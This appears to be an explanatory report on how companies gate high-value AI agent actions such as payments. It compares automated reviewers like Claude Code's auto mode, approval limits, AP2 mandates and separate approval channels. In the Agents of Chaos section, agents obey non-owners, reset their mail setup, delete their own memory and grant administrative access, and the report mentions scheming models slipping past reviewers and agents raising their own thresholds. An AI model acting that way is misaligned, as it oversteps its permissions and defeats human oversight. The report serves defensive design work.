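The second pass removes most false alarms but also clears some dangerous actions that the first pass caught. The 17% is about nine missed actions out of 52. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also drew the sample from actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

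In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The same mistake could let an accounts-payable agent make an unapproved payment if the classifier treated last week's approval of one payment as consent to another.

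AmPermBench, an independent test, focuses on this kind of uncertainty. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 maintenance requests, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting stale files. They varied how clearly the request was worded, how many items it could cover and how much damage a mistake could do. Each request had a fixed list of permitted targets, alongside similar ones that were forbidden. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when another job with almost the same name had to keep running.

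The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unsafe actions (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones. With auto mode on, the share of tasks that the agent completed safely rose only from 29.7% to 32.8%.

Auto mode does not review edits inside the project folder, which in this test also held the live records of jobs and files. As a result, 51 of the 115 missed unsafe actions never reached the classifier. But the classifier allowed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it did receive, or 70%, so the unreviewed edits explain only a small part of the gap between 17% and 81%.

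The choice of cases probably explains most of the remaining difference between the two rates. Anthropic collected moments in ordinary work when an agent had recognisably gone too far. Ji and colleagues wrote requests in which the permitted and forbidden targets are easy to confuse, and a classifier that cannot read tool results often lacks the information to tell them apart. They say the two rates are not directly comparable. Their test also covers only one agent model on artificial tasks, with one run each. Another language model judged which actions were unsafe, and a human checker agreed with its judgement on 44 of 50 sampled actions.

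Neither rate would necessarily apply to a company's payments. An agent that pays a supplier nobody asked it to pay resembles Anthropic's cases. An agent that must choose between two suppliers with similar names, or between a supplier's old and new accounts, is closer to the cases in AmPermBench.

### Later results

Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public or private. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks before and after these changes, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In Anthropic's own comparison with human testers, auto mode blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. Both tests used actions designed to be dangerous, so they are weak evidence of how auto mode handles the ambiguous requests in AmPermBench.

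Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The Claude result is weak evidence for auto mode itself, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models with no reviewer. The effect of a reviewer is easier to see in Codex, where 19.03% of attempts succeeded without Auto-review. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review. The software developer Simon Willison writes that he would love to believe Anthropic's result but wants "more independent confirmation" (Willison, 2026).

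### Whether the reviewer shares the agent's blind spots

A second model adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In AmPermBench the agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic had said the classifier ran on the same model. If the agent and the classifier misread "my stale job" in the same way, the review won't catch the error. There is a separate dispute over whether such a review amounts to self-approval.

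One reply is to use a reviewer from another developer. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode's rules with an OpenAI model as the classifier and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent. On one set of tasks, 14.8% still ended in harm, compared with 19.7% when the agent needed no approval. On another set, where the user asks the agent to run a tool containing hidden harmful code, the figures were 62.7% and 71.6%.

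Wu and colleagues attribute these misses to a lack of evidence. A command to update a database looks the same whether the program behind it updates the tables or deletes three of them. They therefore paired each task in the second set with a harmless version that had the same request and command. When their own reviewer was given only the text, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions.

Their system, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated environment and gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. If the reviewer refuses, Caper restores the earlier state. With this report, the same reviewer model blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions.

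This is good evidence that a reviewer needs to know what an action will do. It doesn't show how much shared training matters, because Wu and colleagues did not compare reviewers from the agent's own developer with reviewers from other developers on the same requests. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that Auto-review does not protect against scheming, in which a model hides its aims, because the model's requests may look harmless.

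Caper's method would not work for the invoice, because nobody can send 48,000 euros as a trial and then take it back. Like the finance manager, an automated reviewer would need to check the invoice against the company's own records. With those records, it could catch a forged account number even if it ran on the same model as the agent.

Auto mode also depends on the user's judgement. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, found that in its tests auto mode allowed every call when the instruction came from the user. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside, even if the user asks. But if an employee believes a forged invoice and tells the agent to pay it, the classifier may well treat the payment as authorised.

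### Whether results from coding apply to high-value actions

Most of this evidence comes from coding, where most commands are harmless and developers can reverse many mistakes. A high approval rate for such commands is weak evidence that the reviewer would handle large payments safely, and a single missed bad payment is expensive. If the 17% miss rate applied to payments, the company would lose an average of about 8,000 euros per bad 48,000-euro request, no matter how many harmless requests the reviewer handled correctly.

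Supporters can reply that coding agents also take high-value actions. Anthropic reports that auto mode stopped Claude from shutting down processes across roughly two thousand units of running software and deleting training jobs using hundreds of processors. Auto mode also blocked Claude when it had to set up read-only access to billing data and chose a role with full administrative control. But Anthropic selected these successes itself and gave no count of comparable misses.

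In the spring, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". In August, despite the better results, Anthropic still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Wu and colleagues also recommend combining Caper with human review when the stakes are high.

A company can use both kinds of review. In Claude Code, rules that forbid an action or require a person's approval take effect before the classifier, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. The company could require a person's approval for every call to the payment tool and let the classifier handle web requests and file changes. However, the approval request would normally appear in the agent's own session, so the company would still need a gateway to send it to the finance manager's phone.

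## The case for approving limits in advance

A finance manager who approves every invoice often makes the same decision many times. If a supplier charges 48,000 euros a month to lease machinery, the manager gets twelve nearly identical approval cards a year. Supporters of standing limits would have the manager decide once, by permitting one payment a month of up to 48,000 euros to this supplier's account for a year. Software would check each payment against those terms and send the manager a card only if the payment fell outside them.

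One reason to approve limits in advance is that managers can review a budget or a list of payees when it suits them, using contracts and last year's accounts, while single requests arrive at the agent's pace and interrupt other work. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) questioned 16 people before a user study and found that only three read approval prompts carefully. Thirteen used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. This is evidence that single requests get little attention, but it doesn't show that the same people would set good limits.

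The other part is that software can check a limit reliably. Checking that an amount is no more than 48,000 and that an account is on a list gives the same answer every time, and nothing written in an invoice can change it. A limit also lets the company calculate its largest possible loss, whereas an automated reviewer's miss rate gives only an average. If the agent may pay at most 15,000 euros a day without approval, the company cannot lose more than that a day to unapproved payments. That maximum may still be high, at 330,000 euros over a month of 22 working days.

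### One cart or a set of conditions

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, applies this idea to shopping. Google announced it in September 2025, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, is now developing it. AP2 records what a user has authorised in signed documents called mandates. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the merchant's payment processor and to the credential provider, the service that supplies the card details. Each mandate can be closed or open.

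A closed mandate covers one finished cart. The merchant signs the cart, and the agent passes it to a trusted surface, which is a screen that no language model may control. The user reads the cart there, confirms with a fingerprint or similar check, and signs. The mandate contains a cryptographic hash of the cart, which binds the approval to that cart.

An open mandate is for purchases made while the user is away. AP2's documentation gives the example of an agent asked to buy two concert tickets near the main stage, for no more than $1,000, as soon as they go on sale. The agent first restates the request as it understands it, and the user signs the conditions. When the agent finds a suitable cart, it signs a closed mandate with its own key. The merchant and the credential provider then check that the agent's order meets the user's conditions.

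The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires ordinary program code for these checks, even at a company that otherwise uses a language model. The user can restrict the merchants and the items. For example, a mandate might allow one pair of shoes, in red or blue, and one pair of socks. A cart with both red and blue shoes fails, and so does a cart without socks. For the payment, the user can restrict the payees, the amount, the total budget, the dates and the means of payment. A recurrence condition lets the agent reuse a payment mandate at a set frequency and up to a set number of times, such as monthly and up to twelve times for the leased machinery.

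An open mandate names the agent's public key, so another program that obtains a copy cannot use it. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task. Once an agent has presented an open mandate, it must not present another until it receives a receipt showing that the merchant or credential provider rejected the first. This rule is meant to stop an agent from using one permission to buy two different carts. However, the agent has to follow the rule, and AP2 treats agents as potential attackers, so whoever checks the mandates should keep a record of those already used.

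If a merchant cannot tell whether an order meets the conditions, it can return an error, and the user must then approve the exact cart. AP2 thus combines standing limits with per-request approval. It also accepts a signature from an agent provider on a trust list instead of the user's. A company that wants evidence of its manager's decision would therefore need a signature made with the manager's own key.

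A related specification, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), records what a user authorised as a chain of signed constraints, according to Kodathala and colleagues. In principle, anyone checking a purchase could follow the chain back to the limits the user signed.

Kodathala and colleagues also tested the constraint checks in AP2's reference software, which rejected every attempt to extend a mandate to another payee or currency. The software identifies payees by a fixed identifier, so a misleading display name cannot redirect a payment. The researchers also cite *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which found consistency problems in AP2 and three other protocols.

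An accounts-payable agent might not be able to use AP2 yet. According to the documentation, the initial version supports payments such as credit and debit cards, and real-time bank transfers are future work. Both sides of a sale must also support mandates. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for purchases through agents, activates AP2 only when both the merchant and the platform have declared support for it.

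### Which requests should wait

A company that uses standing limits still has to decide which requests fall outside them. The most obvious test is the amount. To choose a threshold, the company can count how many of last year's payments each possible figure would have held for approval. A threshold of 10,000 euros might produce one approval request a day, and one of 1,000 euros might produce thirty.

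A 10,000-euro approval threshold lets through a forged bill for 4,000 euros because it depends only on the amount, not on who gets the money. In ASU, the gateway design by Kodathala and colleagues, the policy can also require approval for any first-time recipient, and the check covers every account number in the request. A familiar supplier with an unfamiliar account number therefore counts as new, so the forged bill would be held for approval whatever its amount.

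Some actions, such as deleting a database, have no amount to limit. A policy should hold these actions for approval when they may be impossible to undo. ASU can require approval for all destructive actions. It also requires approval for any tool that the company has not described to the gateway, because it cannot interpret that tool's arguments.

Unusual context is harder to turn into a rule. ASU can ask for approval when an agent acts on its own initiative, but the gateway relies on the agent to report whether a person requested the action. In one test, the agent's claim that a person had requested a change was enough to skip approval, though the policy otherwise allowed the change. The researchers therefore do not count this trigger as a defence. A company should rely on facts that the agent does not supply, such as a missing purchase order or a second bill in a month from a supplier that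 normally sends only one.

More triggers mean more approval cards, and Kodathala and colleagues simulated the trade-off. Their simulated approver became more likely to approve a request with each card it received in a session. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when every action needed approval and in 62% when none did. When only amounts and new payees triggered a card, the figure was 31%, with 25 percentage points coming from actions that no longer needed approval. Under this narrower policy, the approver made better decisions on the remaining cards, but more attacks went through without review. The ranking of the policies depends on how quickly the approver is assumed to tire, so a company cannot use these figures to set its threshold.

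### Five payments of 9,600 euros

A threshold normally applies to each payment separately. Suppose the supplier splits the 48,000 euros into five bills of 9,600 euros, perhaps because it bills for each delivery. Each bill is below the 10,000-euro threshold, so the agent pays all five without human approval.

The missing safeguard is a limit on the total. If the company adds a daily total of 15,000 euros, a payment of *a* euros goes through without approval only if

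*a* ≤ 10,000 and *S* + *a* ≤ 15,000

where *S* is the amount the agent has already paid that day without approval. For the first bill, *S* is zero and both conditions hold. For the second, *S* + *a* is 19,200, so the gateway holds the payment. *S* stays at 9,600, which means that the gateway holds the other three bills too.

In the ASU tests, split payments always succeeded without a policy limit on the total and never succeeded with one. This follows from the arithmetic, so it mainly confirms that the software counts correctly. Once the total exceeds the limit, ASU requires a new approval even if the manager has already allowed similar payments.

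A limit's period matters as much as its amount. A daily limit resets each morning, so all five bills would pass if the supplier sent one a day. The company could add a monthly limit of 20,000 euros for each supplier, which would let two of the bills through and hold the third. A separate limit across all suppliers would reduce the damage if the agent made the same error on many accounts.

These totals work only if someone keeps a running sum. Two payments of 9,600 euros together exceed a signed budget of 15,000 euros, but both fit within it if the software checks each one alone. AP2's documentation says that evaluating a budget requires tracking earlier uses of the mandate. But the reference software tested by Kodathala and colleagues adds payments up only if the developer stores the earlier ones and supplies them to the check. Without that record, two payments that were each below the budget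 both passed.

The sum also has to be tracked at a place that all the payments pass through. A merchant knows only about its own sales, and a credential provider knows only about payments for which it supplies the card details. For the accounts-payable agent, the natural place is the gateway that holds the bank credentials, provided the agent has no other way to pay.

Even a gateway can miscount if two payments arrive together. Both checks may read *S* as zero before either payment is added, and both may pass. The gateway must therefore check and update the total in one indivisible step, as it does when it marks an approval as used. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a system, Bounded Agents, that tracks an agent's budget and past actions. Its guarantee assumes that it decides on requests one at a time.

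### Permission for similar payments

A company can also create a standing limit from a single approval. When a manager ticks ASU's box to allow similar payments, the gateway uses the payment on the card to write the wider permission.

The amount can vary up to a cap, and free text, such as a payment reference, can vary up to a set length. All other details are fixed, including the recipient, account number, file paths and web addresses. A cap on the amount limits what the company can lose, but a new account number could send the money to someone the manager never considered.

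The permission also has a maximum number of uses, a cap on the total and an expiry time, and it covers only one tool in one session. The formal proof of ASU covers some of these limits. In the model, no later payment can exceed the amount the manager approved, and the agent cannot use the permission more often than its terms allow. A year of monthly lease payments would probably outlast a session, so the company would need something closer to AP2's recurrence condition.

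Reusable approvals make a careless decision more harmful. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who accepts 30% of cards without reading them. In the scenario that tested reusable approvals, attacks succeeded against this approver 30% of the time without the option and 70% of the time with it, because one careless tick also approved later requests. Against a simulated approver who read the main details but sometimes missed a changed recipient, the option reduced the attack success rate from 20% to zero. Both results depend on error rates that the researchers assumed.

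For the leased machinery, one signature would permit twelve payments of 48,000 euros, or 576,000 euros in total. Setting such a limit is itself a high-value action, so it should go through out-of-band approval even if none of the later payments does. The company may want someone more senior than the finance manager to sign it.

### The ConLeash study

Li and colleagues tested whether people will use narrower standing permissions when software offers them. Many agents let a user allow a tool once or always. "Always" may cover far more than the user intended, since choosing it for a search of one project folder also permits searches of the whole disk. ConLeash, their program, sits between the agent and its tools and offers intermediate permissions, such as for one file or the folder that contains it.

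ConLeash describes each tool call by where the information comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does, such as reading or deleting. A call runs without an approval prompt only if all four fall within a permission the user has already granted. Users can also write prohibitions in plain language, and no later approval overrides them.

A language model translates each call into this description and a fixed logic program then makes the decision, so enforcement is exact only if the description is right. On a benchmark that Li and colleagues built, ConLeash made the correct decision in 98.2% of steps. A payment limit needs less interpretation because the amount and account number are already separate fields in the call.

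In the user study, 16 participants each completed three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary tool-wide permissions. The tasks replayed recorded agent sessions, and in some of them the agent went beyond its instructions. Participants chose a scoped "Always Allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% for the tool-wide version with the ordinary prompts. Earlier permissions let 41.9% of tool calls run without a new prompt. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash.

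This suggests that people grant standing permissions more readily when they can narrow them. It doesn't show that they chose the right limits or stopped more bad requests. Testing that would take an experiment comparing the outcomes of user-written rules with those of other kinds of approval. Some of the increase may have come from the interface, which offered several scoped options, while the ordinary prompt had one "Always Allow" button. The sample was small and recruited through university departments and LinkedIn, and each session lasted about an hour with a researcher present.

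Participants also wrote 48 prohibitions, and ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of them. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague to translate. A company that writes limits for an agent could have the same difficulty with a rule such as "pay only our usual suppliers", unless it keeps a list of those suppliers.

In a separate test, Li and colleagues replayed 50 real work sessions containing 291 calls that went beyond an earlier permission. ConLeash detected 95.5% of them, and Claude Code's auto mode detected 2.1%. The comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers labelled the calls by ConLeash's own definition of a boundary. They note that auto mode instead looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves. It may not flag an agent that deletes a folder in the wrong project, even though the deletion exceeds what the user allowed.

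The study is weak evidence about payments. A language model generated the benchmark's 984 sequences of tool calls. Only two of them involved finance, and the agent did not exceed its permission in either. ConLeash cannot express a time limit such as "for today", and its four-part description has no place for an amount. Limits on the 48,000-euro invoice would need both.

### When a payment fits the limit but not the purpose

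The main objection to approving limits in advance is that circumstances change. The manager may sign the lease limit in January, and by June the machinery may have broken down or gone back to the supplier. Another bill for 48,000 euros would still match the approved payee, amount and monthly schedule.

Zhou and Zhang identify this as a general problem with agents. A task can outlast the conditions under which someone approved it, and an agent that has taken over part of the work may continue after the original plan has changed. They argue that systems must reassess permission as the work changes. In accounts payable, the gateway should check that the limit is still in force when it releases the money, even if it already checked when the agent prepared the payment. The manager also needs to be able to withdraw the limit for every agent using it.

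A shorter expiry helps but brings back some of the work the limit was meant to save. If the manager renews the lease limit every quarter, each signature covers 144,000 euros instead of 576,000, and the manager makes four decisions a year instead of one, which is still far fewer than twelve.

A limit approved in advance can also be too strict. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent often receives its authority before its plan is complete, because it discovers what it needs along the way. A limit that fits the original plan may block a legitimate payment, such as one to a new supplier for an urgent repair. If the manager widens the limit to avoid this, the agent can do more than anyone intended.

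A further objection applies even when nothing has changed. According to Kodathala and colleagues, *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of AP2, argues that a valid signature on a mandate does not guarantee that the purchase reflects what the user wanted. This challenges one of AP2's stated principles, "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action". The agent works out what the user wants before drafting the mandate, and AP2 does not specify how. If the agent misunderstands and the user signs without noticing, the purchase can pass every later check even though the user did not want it.

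Supporters can reply that a manager can be just as mistaken about a single request, and that a standing limit caps the loss. The company can also require evidence that a payment still serves its purpose. For example, the gateway could check for a current lease in the company's contract records before each payment, which would stop the June bill if someone had recorded the return of the machinery.

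The signed mandates and receipts would still help in a dispute over an unwanted payment, because they record what the manager allowed and what the agent bought. AP2 leaves payment networks and others to decide who bears the loss.

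## Who may approve, and whether an agent can approve its own request

Holding the 48,000-euro invoice for approval protects the company only if the approver is independent of the agent that made the request. "Self-approval" can refer to at least five situations in which some of that independence is missing:

- The agent answers its own request.
- The agent changes the rule that requires approval.
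- A parent agent approves a request from a sub-agent that it has given work to.
- A model from the same developer as the agent reviews the request.
- The employee who launched the agent approves its request alone.

A company can fix one of these and still have the other four, because each needs a different remedy.

### When the agent answers its own request

An agent can gain the ability to approve its own requests without anyone intending it. *Out-of-band approval* (Kwak, 2026) describes teams that give an agent an administrator's credential so that it can work without constant interruptions. When the software holds one of the agent's commands for review, it checks only whether the approving account has permission to approve. The administrator's account does, so the agent can approve its own command. Someone who stole the credential could do the same.

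Here the same credential makes and approves the request. Kwak's employer, AlpacaX, sells an access-control product called Alpacon, which never accepts approvals made through the command line or access tokens that agents use. When an approval arrives, Alpacon identifies the channel from the credential and checks it against the approval channels the customer has registered, such as the web console or Slack. It does not try to judge from behaviour whether a person is acting, because an agent could imitate human behaviour.

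Overslash's *Approvals*, the guide to another approval product, lists who may answer an agent's request: the user the agent works for, an administrator of the organisation, or an agent above it in a chain of delegation. By default, neither the requesting agent nor unrelated agents may answer. Approvers need their own credentials, so a link to the request is not enough.

However, a person can switch on self-approval for a particular connection between an agent program and Overslash. Overslash rechecks this setting at every call, so switching it off takes effect immediately. Self-approval may suit small tasks for which the user mainly wants a log. For the invoice, it would make the 10,000-euro threshold meaningless.

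Overslash never asks for approval when a request uses a user's own credentials, because it treats the user as the approver. If the finance manager gave the agent their login, Overslash would not ask anyone to approve the payment. This is a realistic concern because NIST has noticed people oversharing credentials with their agents, according to Biometric Update's industry conference report, *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

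### When the agent changes the rule

An accounts-payable agent that can edit its own settings might raise the approval threshold from 10,000 to 50,000 euros, perhaps while trying to fix a failed payment. The gateway would then release the invoice payment without human approval, and every later check would work as configured. To prevent this, the company has to store the threshold where the agent cannot change it and require approval for any change to it.

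*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that lets scientists use coding agents to build and run computations on shared computers. By default, an agent may edit files in the user's project and data folders without asking, but it must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory. Without this rule, the agent could edit its own configuration file and change the permissions meant to restrict it. The agent must also ask every time it submits a computation, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

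These prompts are in-channel confirmations from the coding agent's own permission system. The agent runs under the user's identity with the user's credentials. Thareja and colleagues chose this arrangement so that a computing centre can attribute every job to a user and limit the agent to what that user may do. But the centre cannot tell from its records whether the agent or the user submitted a job. For payments, the threshold should be set on the gateway, under an account that the agent cannot use.

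Neither of the approval products fully removes this problem. Kwak notes that Alpacon's channel rule covers access decisions made while an agent is working, but not changes to the list of people who may approve. Overslash sets a ceiling for each group of users and refuses any request above it outright. Approvers can't raise that ceiling by responding to an approval request, but someone still has to control who can edit it.

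### When another agent or model approves

Large tasks often involve several agents. A planning agent might read the month's invoices and assign each payment to a sub-agent. If the sub-agent lacks permission to pay, Overslash can let the planning agent grant it. Overslash waits a minute before notifying a person so that an agent higher in the chain can answer first.

The parent agent can grant only permissions that it already holds, and for no longer than it holds them. This prevents the two agents from gaining more authority together than the parent had alone. But the parent's approval isn't an independent decision about the payment, because the parent assigned the task and may have misread the same invoice. If the company wants a person to decide, it must not give any agent in the chain permission to make payments above 10,000 euros. The request then passes up the chain until it reaches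 the user.

The reviewer may be another model from the agent's own developer. This is not self-approval in the strict sense if the agent cannot write the reviewer's answer or change the reviewer's instructions, as in Claude Code's auto mode. But the two models may share blind spots, which separate credentials do not remove. Giving the reviewer the company's own purchase records would make its judgement more independent.

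Under Microsoft's ADR 0030, a model's output does not count as human approval, so a company cannot record a model's decision as the finance manager's.

### When the employee approves alone

Suppose an accounts clerk tells the agent to pay an invoice, then receives the approval card on their own phone and accepts it. The agent could not have supplied the approval, but no second person has considered the payment. If the clerk was fooled by a forged invoice, they will probably still believe it when the card arrives. A dishonest clerk could also tell the agent to pay the clerk's own account, then approve the payment. The remedy is to have someone else approve it, as banks do under dual control.

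According to T-Systems' *Approvals & HITL*, the guide to a company platform for agents, the user whose request triggered an action may approve it only if whoever configured the tool has explicitly allowed self-approval. The configuration can also name individual approvers or groups.

If no approvers are named, the agent's owners and everyone with access to the agent may decide, though not on their own requests. That is too broad for the invoice, since an employee who uses the agent to look up supplier addresses could approve a payment of 48,000 euros. The company should name the finance manager and a deputy. It should also check what administrators can do, because according to the T-Systems guide they can always decide any approval, and the guide lists no exception for requests from an administrator's own agent.

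The July draft of *EP Authorization Receipts* goes further and forbids initiators, in the protocol itself, from approving their own actions. With agents, the effect of this rule depends on whom the software records as the initiator. If it records only the agent, the clerk who launched the agent counts as a different party and may approve. A company that wants two people involved must also record the clerk as an initiator.

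Other products let one person both request and approve an action. Overslash always accepts approval from the user the agent works for. Alpacon lets someone make a request from the command line and approve it in Slack, which Kwak defends because a workspace with one administrator would otherwise need a second one. AlpacaX plans to add a rule that requires two different people.

### Separate channels and separate people

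Two separate requirements underlie these product rules. *Channel separation* means that no credential the agent holds can approve its requests. *Person separation* means that a second human must approve them. Kwak notes that two of NIST's security controls, on separation of duties and dual authorization, require separate people, so Alpacon's channel rule alone would not satisfy them.

To check for channel separation, the company needs to list everything the agent can reach. Kodathala and colleagues include the agent's memory, every tool it can use, every screen or chat it can read or write, the machine it runs on and any credentials stored there. For the accounts-payable agent, the list might include the company mailbox and a browser where someone is still logged in.

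The following table applies each requirement on its own to the invoice.

| What goes wrong | Separate channel, but the same employee approves | Second person, but no separate channel |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to approve its own payment | Stops it | Stops it only if the agent cannot use the second person's login |
| The agent copies the account number wrongly | Can stop it if the employee checks the number | Can stop it if the second person checks the number |
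| The employee believes a forged invoice | Probably does not stop it | Can stop it if the second person checks other records |
| The employee sends the money to their own account | Does not stop it | Can stop it unless the second person colludes or approves without checking |
| The agent raises the threshold to 50,000 euros | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |

A two-person rule relies on separate channels because an agent that holds both people's passwords could fill both roles. Separate channels alone don't protect the company from mistakes or fraud by the employee who instructs the agent. For payments above 10,000 euros, a company with enough staff should use both a two-person rule and separate channels. A business with one owner can still use separate channels, and could replace the second person with another check, such as a call to the supplier.

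Even a well-designed channel rule fails if the approver gives the agent access to the channel. Kwak acknowledges that Alpacon cannot detect this when the approver lets an agent use a browser that is already logged in. An agent that needs a browser should have a separate profile without the approver's login.

### Agents that took the wrong person's word

Keeping the agent out of the approval channel does little good if someone other than the intended approver can answer on it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports several cases in which agents failed to establish who was giving an instruction. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to find weaknesses in agents that ran on OpenClaw and had access to email and the chat service Discord. Each agent had an owner, the person who configured it and could change its permissions. Everyone else was a non-owner.

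In one case, a non-owner asked an agent to delete an email. The agent lacked a tool for that and proposed resetting its whole email setup instead. It asked for confirmation twice, received it both times from the same non-owner, and went ahead. The agent lost access to its mail and the owner had to reinstall the mail server, but the email remained in the provider's mailbox. Asking twice did not help because the agent never checked whether the person answering had the authority to decide.

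In another case, an agent accepted a displayed name as evidence that it was talking to its owner. It then deleted the files that held its memory and settings and gave administrative access to someone else. The agent had earlier noticed a mismatch by comparing permanent account identifiers, but it did not repeat that check in a new conversation. After the two-week study, the same weakness led an agent to email its contacts a false accusation against a named person.

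Kodathala and colleagues describe a third failure from the study. Two agents rightly distrusted an email but tried to verify their owner's identity by asking an account that might itself have been compromised. They needed to reach the owner by another route. A finance manager would make the same mistake by calling the number on a suspicious invoice to ask whether it was genuine.

Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures in early-stage software, so their cases are good evidence that an agent may misidentify the person instructing it, but not of how often this happens. They suggest putting the owner's permanent account identifier in the agent's instructions, though they note that this helps only on platforms with such identifiers. For payments, it is safer to use a gateway that accepts only the finance manager's signature, because that check does not depend on whom the agent believes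 it is talking to.

### Registering the approver

The gateway can check a signature only against a key that it already associates with the finance manager, so the check depends on the manager having registered that key. ASU requires a one-time token to register a first passkey, and the token must reach the approver out-of-band. The operator can create an enrolment link for this purpose. The company should not send that link to a mailbox the accounts-payable agent can read, but could give it to the manager in person.

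Replacing the manager's lost phone requires the same care. If the help desk will register a new one after a single email, the approval process is only as secure as that email. Gervais argues in *What proof of human presence must mean* that any fallback needs controls suited to the action it can approve. For example, NIST requires an alternative to biometric login, but a company can limit that alternative to approving small payments.

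After registration, what a signature shows about the signer depends on which check the device required. WebAuthn, the passkey standard, distinguishes *user presence*, normally a touch, from *user verification*, which may use a PIN, a password or a biometric check. ASU requires verification, but Gervais notes that a successful result does not by itself identify which method the device used. If the manager's assistant knows the phone's PIN, the gateway may be unable to tell which of them approved the payment.

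### Face and fingerprint checks

In late 2026 several companies announced biometric checks to narrow this gap. One of them, iProov, launched a service on 22 October based on the Human Approval and Presence Specification (HAPS), an open specification released in September. For the invoice, it would work as follows:

1. A policy program holds the payment and calls iProov's service.
2. The service shows the finance manager, as the named approver, the exact payment.
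3. If the manager approves, the service checks their face to confirm that the right person is present.
4. The service issues a signed credential that works once and only for that payment.
5. The payment goes through if its details still match the credential.

Biometric Update's *Trust Stamp adds biometric consent checks for AI agent transactions* describes a similar product for banks, announced in November. Customers first enrol their face. When an agent starts a transaction that needs approval, either the agent or the bank can trigger a request by text message, email or push notification. The customer then sees the transaction details and takes a live selfie. Letting the agent trigger the request does not by itself let it approve the transaction, but the bank should not rely on the agent to decide when approval is necessary.

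Oracle has announced plans to let applications require biometric verification from an authorised employee before an agent carries out a sensitive operation. Token, a security company, has introduced a smart card with a fingerprint reader, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (2026). The card produces signed logins and works alongside the company's earlier software for approving agents' actions.

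The evidence for these products comes mainly from the vendors. iProov's announcement includes no test results for the new service, although the company says governments and large organisations already use its face checks. Its chief executive argues that "agents will never have faces". That is true, but face checks rely on camera images, and Gervais warns that someone could replay or inject a matching image if the system cannot trust how the device captured it. Liveness detection is meant to prevent this by looking for signs that the image came from a living person at that moment.

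### What proof of presence leaves unproved

Even a perfect face check confirms only that the finance manager was in front of the phone at 10:15, not that they meant to approve anything. A phone's camera can capture a face during ordinary use, so NIST requires a deliberate action, such as pressing a button, when a face serves as a login. But a manager who deliberately logs in hasn't necessarily approved this payment.

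Tsipursky, in *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, describes an employee who verifies her identity and approves an agent's order for replacement machinery. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet and changes the quantity and the delivery address. The identity check is still correct, but she never approved the new order, and only binding her approval to the details of the original order would stop the new one.

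Biometric Update's *Oracle plans biometric approval for AI agents, taps OpenAI for security testing* points out that verifying someone's identity does not establish that they are authorized to approve a particular action. The finance manager would still pass the face check after moving to another department last week. The gateway must check a current list of approvers and their limits each time, and the company needs to remove people from the list when their jobs change.

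Gervais adds that no approval process can prove that the person understood the decision, acted without coercion or chose wisely. Biometrics make the manager harder to impersonate, but they do not help the manager judge the payment.

### Whether the approver needs a separate device

Many of these designs send the approval request to a phone, which wastes time and money if the employee could approve just as safely on the computer where the agent runs. Kodathala and colleagues compared ASU with a version that showed the same trusted card on the agent's own machine, without a second device or a signature. They ran 28 variants of attack scenarios against five kinds of simulated approver.

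The second device added no measurable benefit in these experiments. The two versions had the same attack success rate in 137 of the 140 combinations, and ASU differed in the other three only because it offered permission for similar actions. The results were also identical in all the tests based on AgentDojo's simulated office tasks.

However, the tests could not have shown a benefit from using a separate phone. They assumed that an attacker controlled the agent but never the display on its machine, so the card there was as trustworthy as the card on the phone. The simulated approvers also followed the same fixed rules for reading a card on either device. A person might pay more attention to a separate phone, or less if the screen is small, but testing this would require a study with people.

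To measure the security benefit, researchers would have to include cases in which the agent's whole machine is compromised. Software with that access could interfere with what the employee sees or answer in their place. A phone outside its reach would still show the real payment and require the manager to respond on the phone. Kodathala and colleagues conclude that a second device is worth using when the agent's machine may be compromised, or when the company may later need to show someone else a signed approval.

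A separate device also matters when the agent operates a computer by moving the pointer and typing, because it might be able to press an approve button on its own screen. One solution is to require a physical action that software cannot perform. Tempo's *human authorization in agentic workflows* explains that the company wanted approvals of software changes to need a gesture from the person at the keyboard, because malware could otherwise approve them with credentials stored on the machine. The gesture keeps software from answering the request, but the employee still needs a trustworthy display to know which change they are approving.

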